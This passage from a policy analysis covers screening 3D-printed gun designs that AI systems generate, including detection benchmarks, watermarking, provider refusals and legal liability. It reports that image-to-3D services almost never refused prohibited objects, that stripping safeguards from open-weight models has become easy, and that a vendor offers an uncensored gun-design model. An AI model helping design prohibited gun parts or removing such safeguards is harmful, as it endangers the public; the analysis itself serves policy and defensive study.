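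| Customer check | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |

The entries for exact and edited copies rest on published tests. For new designs they are mostly inference.

The best evidence on edited copies is Columbia University's benchmark of conversion devices, described in Section 5. It scored each program by the chance that it would rank a random device above a random harmless file. File hashing scored 0.50, no better than chance. The three programs that analysed shape all scored above 0.99, and no single kind of disguise brought any of them much below that. They took between 46 and 119 milliseconds per file on a laptop, compared with 1 millisecond for hashing. A screener can therefore detect most edited copies of these devices quickly, provided it has the complete model and not just G-code.

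The same benchmark can't be used to fill in the columns for new designs. It included nearly 330 versions of each of its 28 devices, and Columbia doesn't report keeping any device entirely out of the training data, so the programs had probably trained on other versions of every device in the test. The 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues had the same limitation. Columbia's researchers call novel designs "the hard case" and think catching them would take software that assesses whether a shape could work as a device.

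The company behind 3D GUN'T says the product uses AI to recognise new or modified designs, according to 3DPrint.com's *Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*. That may be true, but the company doesn't appear to have published a miss rate for either.

Human review would be less effective in practice than it looks in the table, because staff at a site like Thingiverse never see a new design that the software misses. A print service can partly avoid this problem, because an employee handles every finished part.

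### Why a library of known files protects less

New York's law requires more than matching. Under the New York State Senate's text, the detection algorithm must determine whether a file "can be used" to program a printer to make a gun or an illegal gun part. Taken literally, this covers a part that nobody has drawn before. But the only resource the law provides for developers is a library of known files and scans of seized guns, which the state may decide not to build. ABC News describes the expected method as comparing each design with a library and rejecting those that are similar.

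A library works well when many people use the same design. Suppose 200 people will each print the same design once, and police recover a copy after the tenth print. Once the state adds the file to the library and printers download the update, the software can stop up to 190 further prints.

Now suppose that each of those 200 people asks an AI system for a design of their own. After ten recoveries, the library has ten new files, but none of the other 190 people is using any of them. The new files help only if the remaining designs resemble them, so the state has done ten times the work and may not have blocked any of the other 190 designs.

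The state might not obtain the ten files. Investigators can download a published design, but a design made on request may exist only on one computer, whose owner can delete it after printing. The state could still scan the seized guns, but only after someone has made them.

A simple formula shows how much the mix of designs matters. Let k be the share of prohibited jobs that use a known design or an edited copy, c the share of those that the software catches, and n the share of new designs that it catches. The software then catches

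kc + (1 − k)n

of all prohibited jobs. Suppose it catches 95% of known designs and 20% of new ones. Both figures are invented, and the second is little more than a guess.

| Jobs that use a known design | Prohibited jobs caught |
|---|---|
| 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 28% |

The software is the same in every row. It would score 95% each time on a benchmark of only known designs, so the state's screening could get much worse without any change in the test results.

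The shift may be slow. One advantage of a well-known design is that other people have already fired it, and AI systems still often fail at mechanisms with several parts. AI designs may also vary less than in the example of 200 people, because similar requests to the same system may produce similar answers. The pistol that Cody Wilson presented in October 2026 closely resembles an earlier single-shot printed pistol, as Tom's Hardware reports, and the AI model behind it learned from an existing collection of gun files. A library that included the earlier pistol might have matched the new one.

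But resemblance in a photograph doesn't guarantee that software will find a match. Hawking relays a firearms historian's observation that the pistol's trigger guard is unfinished, for no apparent reason, and that its grip appears to be upside down. A person still recognizes it as a pistol, but a geometry search counts these oddities as differences. Nobody seems to have run this file through such a search.

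If AI designs do cluster, a state could use AI systems to produce likely designs and add them to its library in advance. Liu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in their 2026 filter study, generating harmful objects to train and test their filters. For working gun parts, this would mean a government creating new gun designs and, under New York's law, sharing them with printer makers and software vendors. A leak would do more damage because the library would cover more designs.

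### Do parts that must fit keep a recognisable shape?

A frame is useless if the other parts don't fit it, so supporters of screening can reasonably argue that there is a limit to how much a new design can differ from earlier ones. Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, found that hybrid designs, which are only partly printed, and designs that complete a kit of ready-made gun parts had become more popular because they are more reliable and perform better than fully printed guns.

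For example, every case for a particular phone needs openings for the camera and the charging socket in the same places, whatever the designer does with the back. A program with a list of those positions for each phone could identify which phone a case was for, even if it had no earlier copy of the design.

A detector built this way would look for the features that let a part accept factory components and ignore the rest. Its list of features would grow with the number of gun models that manufacturers sell, which changes slowly, rather than with each new frame someone draws. 3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University seem to plan something similar in the project they announced in 2024. Their announcement mentions "unique design signatures", and Fabbaloo suggests that developers should label the important features of each gun part so that the software can find them even among other structures.

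Most of the methods in Section 4 would not check fit well because they measure the whole object. The D2 curve, for example, records distances between random pairs of points on the surface. If the surfaces that touch factory parts make up 10% of a frame's area, both points land on them in only 1% of pairs (0.1²). The other 99% include at least one point on a surface that the designer was free to change. A detector based on fit needs to compare small regions of the shape, which takes more computing and makes accidental matches with harmless objects more likely.

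Harmless objects can have the same fit as prohibited ones. A cleaning tool or a training dummy may have to fit a real gun, and an airsoft gun may copy a real one's dimensions so that it can take the same accessories. A detector that checked only for fit would flag some of these objects. To avoid that, a detector would have to find several features together, in the right arrangement, before it stopped a print job.

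The argument also covers only guns that use factory-made gun parts. As Section 1 noted, European designers try to avoid the regulated ones. A part that accepts ordinary hardware has the same connecting features as many harmless objects. If American printers became good at detecting frames that fit factory parts, some designers would presumably start avoiding regulated parts too.

Weinberg's statement that "there are many ways to design any individual part" of a gun is right for a lever or a spring considered alone. It is less true of a frame, which has to hold a particular manufacturer's components, and still less true of a conversion device, which has to work inside an existing gun. These constraints give some hope of catching new designs for frames and conversion devices, the two kinds of part that matter most under American law, but almost none of catching designs of an unfamiliar kind.

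Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the proposed screening to a phone app that identifies trees and flowers from a photograph, according to ABC News. Such an app can identify a daisy it has never been shown because daisies inherit their shape from other daisies. Printed parts don't inherit a shape, so the main reason to expect two independent designs to look alike is that they have to fit something else.

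### Checks that don't depend on the design

Customer checks don't require an earlier file. A print service can ask what any part is for. It can also notice that a new customer wants several small steel mechanisms sent to a freight depot, or that someone whose order it refused last month has come back under a similar name. But these checks have always been weak against a person with a clean record and a plausible story. They also work only if the customer orders through a company. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told the Associated Press, in an article that ABC News republished, that criminals may take their printing elsewhere.

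A different approach is to accept that some parts will get printed and make them easier to trace. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) describes several ways to do this. Investigators can try to match fine marks on a printed gun to the nozzle or bed of a particular printer. Manufacturers could have each printer add a hidden code to everything it makes, as many paper printers already do with tiny yellow dots. Plastic suppliers could mix in chemical markers that identify the batch. Switzerland has required markers of this kind in explosives since the 1980s.

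These methods would work equally well on a downloaded frame and on one newly designed by an AI system. They also avoid the false refusals described in Section 5, because they don't block any print jobs. But tracing begins only after police recover a gun, which may be after someone has used it. A code identifies the printer, and linking the printer to its owner requires a record of the sale. Owners can also replace firmware that adds codes, a weakness Weinberg identifies in screening software too. And putting a code on every toy and vase intrudes considerably on people who have done nothing wrong.

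### What AI changes

People were redesigning gun files long before AI could help. By April 2023, Schaufelbühl and colleagues had collected data on more than 2,100 plans for printed guns. Veilleux-Lepage notes that many such designs are "remixes", or modified versions of earlier ones, and that small changes can be enough to escape a fixed database. In 2024, he proposed a classifier that learns common features, in response to these changes by human designers.

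People often edit harmless files too. A study of six years of activity on Thingiverse, described in 3DPrint.com's *Thingiverse 3D Design Remixing*, found that over half of the site's designs were based on remixes. A screener therefore can't treat a file as suspicious just because it has been edited.

When Defense Distributed published the first all-plastic pistol in 2013, no library of known designs could have contained anything like it. A detector faces the same problem today when it screens an unfamiliar kind of design.

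AI could increase the number of people who can produce a new design. Until now, people who couldn't use CAD software had to rely on files that others had drawn. *Printing Terror*, a study of right-wing extremists' use of printed guns, argues that printing had already greatly reduced the cost and skill involved in making a gun. Design remained the harder part, and a fairly small number of people did it for everyone else.

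Wilson wants to remove that limit. He says he made the pistol through ordinary conversation with his AI tool and that anyone else could do the same (Landymore, 2026, Futurism). Justin Wagner of Everytown told The Verge that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry". Hawking reports that Wilson also predicts new designs will appear much faster through exchanges between users and AI.

Wilson has long experience with printed guns, so the demonstration doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. A fair test would give the tool to people without that experience and have experts assess the results without anyone printing them.

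A beginner also has little reason to ask for a new design while tested ones are easy to download. That would change if an effective library let printers block the tested files, because a new design would then be worth the extra trouble. Demand for AI designs therefore depends partly on how well screening works, and a state that measured its library's success in the first year might overestimate how well it would work later.

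With AI-generated designs, a classifier has the same task as before but performs it more often, and a print service can still ask its customers the same questions. The library of known files faces a new kind of problem, because adding a file is only worthwhile if other people are going to use it.

### How image and DNA screening have coped

Two other screening systems have already had to deal with items that AI made and no list contained.

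Online platforms look for child-abuse images mainly by comparing uploads with lists of images that investigators have already confirmed. The usual fingerprints, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, tolerate resizing and small edits, so they are more like geometry matching than the exact hashes in Section 4. But a newly generated image is not on any list, so platforms have added classifiers that assess the content of an image. Google was offering one in 2018, before image generators were widely available, because newly taken photographs were missing from the lists too. When AI increased the number of unlisted images, platforms could use the classifiers already developed for new photographs.

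Gun parts are harder to confirm by eye than abusive images. A trained reviewer can usually confirm that an image flagged by a classifier is abusive by looking at it, but a gun part is prohibited for what it does, which a picture of the mesh may not reveal. Platforms also scan images on their own servers, while a check inside a home printer is closer to Apple's 2021 proposal to check photographs on its customers' phones. Apple dropped that plan the following year because of strong objections.

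Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and that updates improved detection considerably.

That is encouraging, because a system built around known items improved without having a copy of every new one. But a redesigned protein generally has to keep much of the original's structure to keep its function, which gave the screeners something to search for. The need to fit factory parts similarly limits changes to a gun frame, but it affects only part of the shape and doesn't apply to every gun.

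The updates were also much easier to deliver. A DNA company runs the software on its own computers, so it can install a new version quickly, and it can hold a doubtful order while it contacts the customer. Print services can do much the same. The owner of a home printer can leave it offline for years, and there is no company to hold a doubtful print.

### A test that would settle it

Software makers could measure how well their programs recognise new designs by testing them on designs kept out of the library and the training data. None of the gun-part experiments discussed here clearly both did this and published the error rates.

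Columbia could run a small version now. It would remove one of its 28 devices from the library, along with every altered copy, check whether the program still caught it, and repeat this for each device. At 107 milliseconds per file, the geometric program could measure all 13,600 shapes in the collection in about 24 minutes, although the classifiers would need retraining for each device. Because all 28 fit the same brand of pistol, the results would also directly test the fit argument. If fit does preserve a recognisable shape, a program with the other 27 devices in its library should have a good chance of catching the one removed.

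But twenty-eight designs are too few to show that the program rarely misses new ones. Even if it caught all 28, its miss rate on new designs could be about 10%, since a program with that rate would catch 28 independent designs about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). Altered copies don't increase the sample, because 330 versions of one device are still one design. To show that the program misses fewer than 1% of new designs, the test would need about 300 of them without a miss. Columbia's target for real use is fewer than one miss in 1,000, which would require about 3,000 new designs without a miss. That is more than all the plans of every kind that Schaufelbühl and colleagues counted, so nobody could yet demonstrate such a rate for new designs.

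A full test would have to meet several other conditions:

- **Keep families together.** If a design is in the test, its remixes must stay out of the library. Otherwise the program may pass by recognising a relative.
- **Report each distance separately.** One overall figure could hide a total failure on new designs behind thousands of easy copies.
- **Fix the false-positive rate first.** A program can catch any new design by flagging everything. Each program should run at the same rate, perhaps one harmless file in 10,000, before anyone counts its misses.
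- **Include AI designs on both sides.** If only the prohibited files came from AI systems, a classifier could score well by recognising the style of the generator.
- **Count only parts that would work.** A program shouldn't lose marks for allowing an AI design that is gun-shaped but useless. Government firearms examiners would probably have to make that judgement, in a secure laboratory that published the error rates and kept the files.

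Catch rates could differ considerably between parts. A program might catch most new conversion devices but hardly any new frames, and a state could then reasonably require screening for conversion devices but not for frames. If the catch rate on new designs were barely higher than the false-positive rate, the program would be recognising only designs it already had on file, however its maker described it.

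New York is well placed to arrange such a test, because its working group has to recommend minimum performance standards and the state may collect the designs. But under the New York State Senate's text, the library "shall be made available" to printer manufacturers and expert software vendors. Once a vendor has trained its program on a file, that file can't be used to test whether the program recognises something new. The state would need a second collection that no vendor ever sees, and the law doesn't mention one.

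## Who could stop a prohibited AI-generated design, and does the law require it?

The AI provider has the best chance of stopping a prohibited design, because it receives the request before any file exists. None of the gun laws discussed here requires it to. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a single gun part falls outside it. A provider might still be liable for a design it supplies, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

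### Who escapes each check

Someone who asks an AI system for a prohibited part and then has it made could meet a check in three places.

| | AI provider | Print service | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to go on | The request in words, the earlier conversation and every draft | The customer, the material and the part | The job |
| What it can do | Refuse, check the finished shape, keep records | Ask questions, refuse, hold back the part | Refuse to start |
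| Who escapes | People who run a model on their own computer | Owners of home printers | Owners of older or modified machines |

A person who runs a model at home and prints on an old machine avoids all three checks. Someone with an old printer and an ordinary chatbot account still has to get past the chatbot, and someone who runs their own model but wants a steel part probably has to go through a print service.

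People who 3D-print firearms usually seem to do so at home. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a study of media and police reports, collected 186 cases. Only 62 included information about equipment, but those involved 106 printers. Police reports probably over-represent people with home workshops, because a part ordered from a print service leaves no printer to seize.

A check by the AI provider also intrudes less on privacy than one at the printer, because the provider has just generated the design on its own server. The privacy objection to sending files to a company's server, which Rory Mir of EFF repeated to Fortune (2026), therefore has less force. Keeping the conversation for months in case the police ask for it is a separate and larger intrusion.

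### What AI providers forbid

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its products to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids producing, modifying or designing weapons. Google's policy instead prohibited help with illegal activities, including access to illegal or regulated goods. This kind of rule is harder to apply to home-made guns, because making the same frame may be legal in one state and a crime in another, and the model may not have the user's location.

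These policies bind the customer. The response to a particular request depends on how the company trained the model and what filters it runs. The best-known chatbots will probably decline plainly dangerous requests, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, but its examples concern explosives, drugs and planned violence, not CAD. Nobody appears to have published how often the leading chatbots refuse to design a gun part, or how often they mistakenly refuse to design a harmless bracket. The Tumbler Ridge case in Section 7 suggests that refusals don't always hold.

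Companies that build CAD tools on top of someone else's model may leave it to that model's provider to block prohibited designs. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation and Text-Based B-Rep Primitive* (2026), which presents a system for turning text into CAD models, lists the design of "harmful or regulated objects" among its risks. It recommends human review and specialised safety checks before anyone uses the output, which leaves both to the user.

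### A test of image-to-3D services

Liu and colleagues, whose filters Section 4 described, first tested whether existing services that turn a picture into a mesh would refuse prohibited objects. They sent their 114 photographs of such objects, and altered versions of them, to two commercial services. Of 1,057 images, three (0.28%) triggered a moderation warning, and all three were images the team had deliberately degraded. The services were probably not screening for weapons at all.

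The meshes were recognisable but often imprecise. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the dangerous features survived, the six models averaged about 3 on the original photographs. A 3 means the shape and proportions were right but the fine details were smoothed over. Those details matter a great deal in a part that has to fit other parts, so the services' failure to refuse did not mean they were supplying working gun parts.

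The team then tried to build a better defence from three layers:

- **A filter on the photograph.** This cut the share of harmful shapes that got through from 100% to about 30%, and refused about 4% of ordinary requests.
- **Retraining the generator.** The researchers rendered 200 harmful objects from 24 angles each and trained the model to answer every one of those images with a plain cube. They trained it on 250 ordinary objects at the same time so that it wouldn't forget how to make them. The harmful share fell below 5%, and wrongful refusals rose to about 11%.
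- **A filter on the finished mesh.** This brought the harmful share below 1%, with wrongful refusals still at about 11%.

If one request in 10,000 were prohibited, as in the example in Section 5, a wrongful refusal rate of 11 per cent would mean that a million requests brought 99 correct refusals and about 110,000 wrong ones. No company could review that many by hand. A wrongful refusal does less harm at the design stage than at the printer, since the user can quickly reword the request, but a service that refused one legitimate request in nine would soon lose customers. The photograph filter alone looks like a better choice, although it lets through almost a third of the harmful shapes.

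Retraining also worked on only one kind of generator. Another kind first builds a rough structure and then fills in the detail. Retraining the detail stage changed nothing, and retraining the structure stage made ordinary objects come out in fragments.

### Models that no company supervises

A filter on a company's server does not restrict people who run their own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing such a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. The developers also don't know how people use their models. Changes made by retraining, which Liu and colleagues tried, do remain in the downloaded copy, but whoever downloads it can train it again.

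For image-to-3D systems, a user loses little by switching from a commercial model to an open one. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the best open model and the leading commercial one in how well dangerous features survived (p = 0.163). Switching may matter more for mechanisms with several parts, since the scores in Section 7 varied widely between models. If the provider of the strongest model refused a request, the user could still get a worse result elsewhere until open models catch up.

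Some providers don't want to refuse requests. Cody Wilson's gun-design tool answers any question about firearms and picks out parts for a build, according to Landymore. The Weekly Reload Podcast reports that ChatGPT's refusals may give the tool an advantage, that Wilson hopes to build a business around an uncensored model, and that the tool has the same accuracy problems as other AI systems. Wilson has an obvious interest in the claim about the tool's advantage, but not in the one about its accuracy problems.

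A business like this has a name, an address and customers, so the law can reach it more easily than someone running a model at home. Distribution laws work best on such companies (see Section 2).

### Could a file carry a record of its origin?

A provider could label each design it generates so that a print service or printer could identify its source. The simplest label is metadata, a line of text in the file that names the AI system and perhaps the request. A CAD model has plenty of room for this text, but a binary STL file has only an 80-character header, which exporting software may overwrite. A slicer need not copy the text into the G-code, and even if it did, the printer would ignore the line unless its maker had written firmware to check for it.

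A digital signature would make the label hard to forge, but like the hashes in Section 4, it depends on the file's exact bytes. Exporting the model to a mesh produces new bytes, so every program that changes the file would have to check the old signature and issue its own.

The provider could instead hide the record in the shape by moving surfaces very slightly in a pattern that software can read. Such a watermark can survive export because export preserves the shape. Slicing is more likely to damage it. G-code typically records horizontal positions to a thousandth of a millimetre, so a shift of 0.01 mm in a side wall could survive, but the slicer samples the object's height only once per layer, or every 0.2 mm for the bracket in Section 1. A home printer is accurate to perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, so the 0.01 mm shift would be lost in the finished part. A shift ten times larger might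 survive printing but spoil a part like the hinge in Section 7, which had only 0.1 mm of clearance on each side of its pin.

All of this assumes that the provider supplies a file. But a language model often supplies a short program, which the user's own CAD software turns into a solid. The provider never handles the mesh, and the user can easily delete a comment in the program.

A surviving mark wouldn't help a printer identify prohibited designs, because an AI-generated shelf bracket would carry the same mark as an AI-generated receiver. A missing mark wouldn't rule out an AI-generated receiver either, because open-weight models need not add one. The mark would be more useful to investigators, who could use the request number in a seized file to ask the provider which account made it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images,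 video and text. It doesn't list three-dimensional models, although a CAD program written in Python is arguably text.

### Reading the laws against one request

Suppose an unlicensed person in the United States asks an AI company's online system for a prohibited frame, receives a file and prints it. The table gives the likely answers under the laws described so far.

| Question | Likely answer | How firm it is |
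|---|---|---|
| Can the user break the law by making the part? | Yes, in states that restrict printed guns, whoever or whatever drew it | Settled |
| Do the printer laws depend on where the file came from? | No | Settled by New York's text; California's standard doesn't exist yet |
| Does the company "distribute" the file? | Probably, if it sends a finished file | Argued |
| Must the company know what it is sending? | In California, yes for distribution; recklessness is enough for helping with manufacture | The wording is settled, its use against an AI company is argued |
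| Does US platform immunity protect the company? | Probably not | Argued |
| Does the developer of an open-weight model distribute what its users generate? | Probably not | Argued |

New Jersey's definition of distribution includes giving and displaying, so a company that sends a file from its server to a user seems to be distributing it. The company could reply that the user made the design with a tool, as customers of ordinary CAD software do, and that nobody accuses CAD companies of distributing their customers' drawings. This argument is stronger if the user specified every dimension than if the system generated the design from a one-sentence prompt.

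With an open-weight model, the generated file never leaves the user's computer. The developer has distributed a model that can produce millions of different objects, and calling that model a gun file would be a stretch. The lawsuit that California and San Francisco brought in February 2026 doesn't raise this difficulty, because it concerns existing gun code (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites distributing 3D-printed gun*, 2026).

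The federal export rule has a special provision for files posted on the internet, but it probably doesn't cover a private answer to one user. The usual exemption for published information wouldn't cover a private answer either, so the company could still need a licence under the ordinary rules to send gun-making technology to a user abroad.

California's civil law applies to a person who "knowingly distributes" gun-making code or causes someone else to distribute it. A separate provision makes it unlawful to help with the illegal manufacture of guns "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The criminal version requires knowing or willful conduct, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

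An AI company answers millions of requests that no employee reads, so it can say it didn't know about a particular one. That defence is weaker if the company's filter flagged the request and the system answered anyway. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, and a plaintiff might cite published tests as evidence that the company knew of the risk, such as the one in which commercial services flagged three of 1,057 images. The company would answer that knowing about a general risk of misuse is different from knowing about a particular crime. That argument would be harder to make for a provider that advertises gun design.

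The knowledge requirement can discourage screening. A company that screens requests and keeps records creates evidence of what it knew, while one that never screens can plead ignorance of each case. Liability for recklessness reduces that advantage but may not remove it. A legislature could encourage screening by protecting providers that make a reasonable effort from liability.

A similar protection in California's new printer law shields people from civil liability when they distribute gun code solely for certain purposes, such as developing or testing blocking technology. A company that generates designs for gun parts to test a printer's detection software seems to qualify. The protection less clearly covers a company that generates them to test its own chatbot's refusals, because the law is about printer technology.

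Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many lawsuits over information that another person provides. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. The protection fits well when a file-sharing site hosts a user's upload, even if the user made the file with AI. A company whose own system generated the shape of a receiver appears to be at least partly responsible for creating that design.

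The company's best argument is that its system is a neutral tool that only carries out the user's instructions, and courts have protected neutral tools. But Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that text written by AI would fall outside Section 230's immunity. In 2024 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey, held that TikTok's automated recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore unprotected, even though users had made the videos. A company whose AI generates a design contributes more to the content than TikTok did by recommending videos. Even if courts grant the company immunity, Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions.

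A provider might also invoke the First Amendment. Under Krause's approach in Section 2, it would have to explain who was communicating what to whom, which is harder when no person wrote the file. The conversation that accompanies the file, such as an explanation of how a lever works, has a better claim to protection than the mesh.

The New York State Senate's text of the printer law covers files according to what they can make, regardless of who or what drew them. But the duty falls on people who sell printers. If the screening software misses a new design, nothing in the section makes the AI company that produced the design responsible.

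### Tracing a part to its printer

If every check fails, police may still be able to trace the part to its printer (Section 8). *Improving Estimation of Layer Thickness and Identification of Slicer for 3D Printing* divides research on such tracing into two branches, one on finding marks that a printer leaves by accident and the other on adding marks on purpose.

Kirk Garrison, a criminologist at the San Bernardino Sheriff's Department in California, studies the marks that printers leave by accident. Under a microscope, the paths of the plastic can indicate the printer model, and the metal bed leaves its texture on the underside of the print. Software developed for the project is designed to identify the individual nozzle. *The Fingerprint of 3D-Printed Guns* (Joseph K, 2025) reports that it matched weapon parts to the right printer in 75% of cases. The tests used only one printer model, the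 Prusa MK4S, and owners can replace the parts that leave the marks.

The article doesn't give a rate of false matches, which would matter as much as the 75%. Suppose the software wrongly matched one printer in 100. A match would be fairly strong evidence if police had one suspect with one printer, but searching samples from 5,000 printers would produce about 50 wrong matches and, at best, the right one. Tool marks are therefore more useful for checking a printer police already suspect than for searching a large collection of samples.

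Deliberate marks can carry more information. *Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024) describes hiding a tag inside an object, and a method called G-ID that gives each copy slightly different slicer settings. These settings leave subtle patterns on the surface that software can later recognise. Someone has to record which settings were used for each copy, so G-ID is better suited to a workshop tracking its own products than to police trying to identify an unknown maker.

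Criminal investigators need a code that the printer's owner can't easily remove. *Secure Information Embedding in Forensic 3D Fingerprinting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called SIDE, which can write a number into the object by varying the thickness of its layers. SIDE adds the number at the last step before printing, in a protected part of the processor that ordinary software can't alter. A code added by the slicer would be less secure, because the owner controls the slicer's output. The team built a prototype on a common Creality printer and extended the results to a resin printer.

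SIDE is also designed to work when someone breaks the object and hides some of the pieces. It cuts the number into short strings that are all different, records their order, and adds error-correcting data from which a decoder can rebuild that order. This extra data makes the code longer. By the team's formulas, a 31-bit number, enough to identify about 2.1 billion printers, can become a 176-bit code. An investigator could then read the number from an object broken into three pieces if none were missing, or into two pieces with up to 30 bits lost.

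If each layer held one bit, the code would fit in the shelf bracket, which has 200 layers. A part 10 mm tall would have only 50 layers, so it would need either a shorter code with less protection or several bits per layer. Because conversion devices are small, this limit would affect some of the parts that police most want to trace.

Two theoretical papers address the case where police find only one fragment. *Single Fragment Forensic Coding from Discrepancy Theory* (2025) spreads the information so evenly that any large enough piece contains all of it. Sun, Zhang and Ge (2026), in *Single-Fragment Forensic Coding via Multidimensional Cyclically Permutable Codes*, repeat one block of code throughout the object. A fragment then shows the whole block but from an unknown starting point, like a word written around a ring with no gap. They choose the codes so that every possible starting point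 can be told apart.

For a block with d dimensions, k cells along each side and q possible marks per cell, this takes about d log_q k cells when k is large. The formula reflects the block's kᵈ possible starting points. For a cube of 8 × 8 × 8 cells with two kinds of mark, it gives 3 × 3 = 9 cells out of 512. Alignment therefore needs few cells in theory, though printing 512 readable cells inside a small plastic part is a separate problem.

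The 2025 paper also points out that an offender who owns both the printer and the object can tamper with an embedded code. SIDE leaves out people who build their own printers or buy untraceable ones, on the grounds that this takes expertise and money and makes the prints worse. That is reasonable for beginners but less so for the hobbyists in Section 6 who already modify their machines. Existing printers have no such codes, and neither New York's printer section nor the digest of California's law requires new printers to add them.

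Manufacturers of paper printers have done this at scale. According to Veilleux-Lepage, many had been adding the yellow dots mentioned in Section 8 for years before the public learned of it in 2004. The dots record the printer's serial number and the date and time. Veilleux-Lepage believes they helped to identify Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a classified document. A similar code in a gun part would lead police to the machine that printed it, not to the AI system behind the design, but they could use the date to decide which day's conversations to request from the AI provider.
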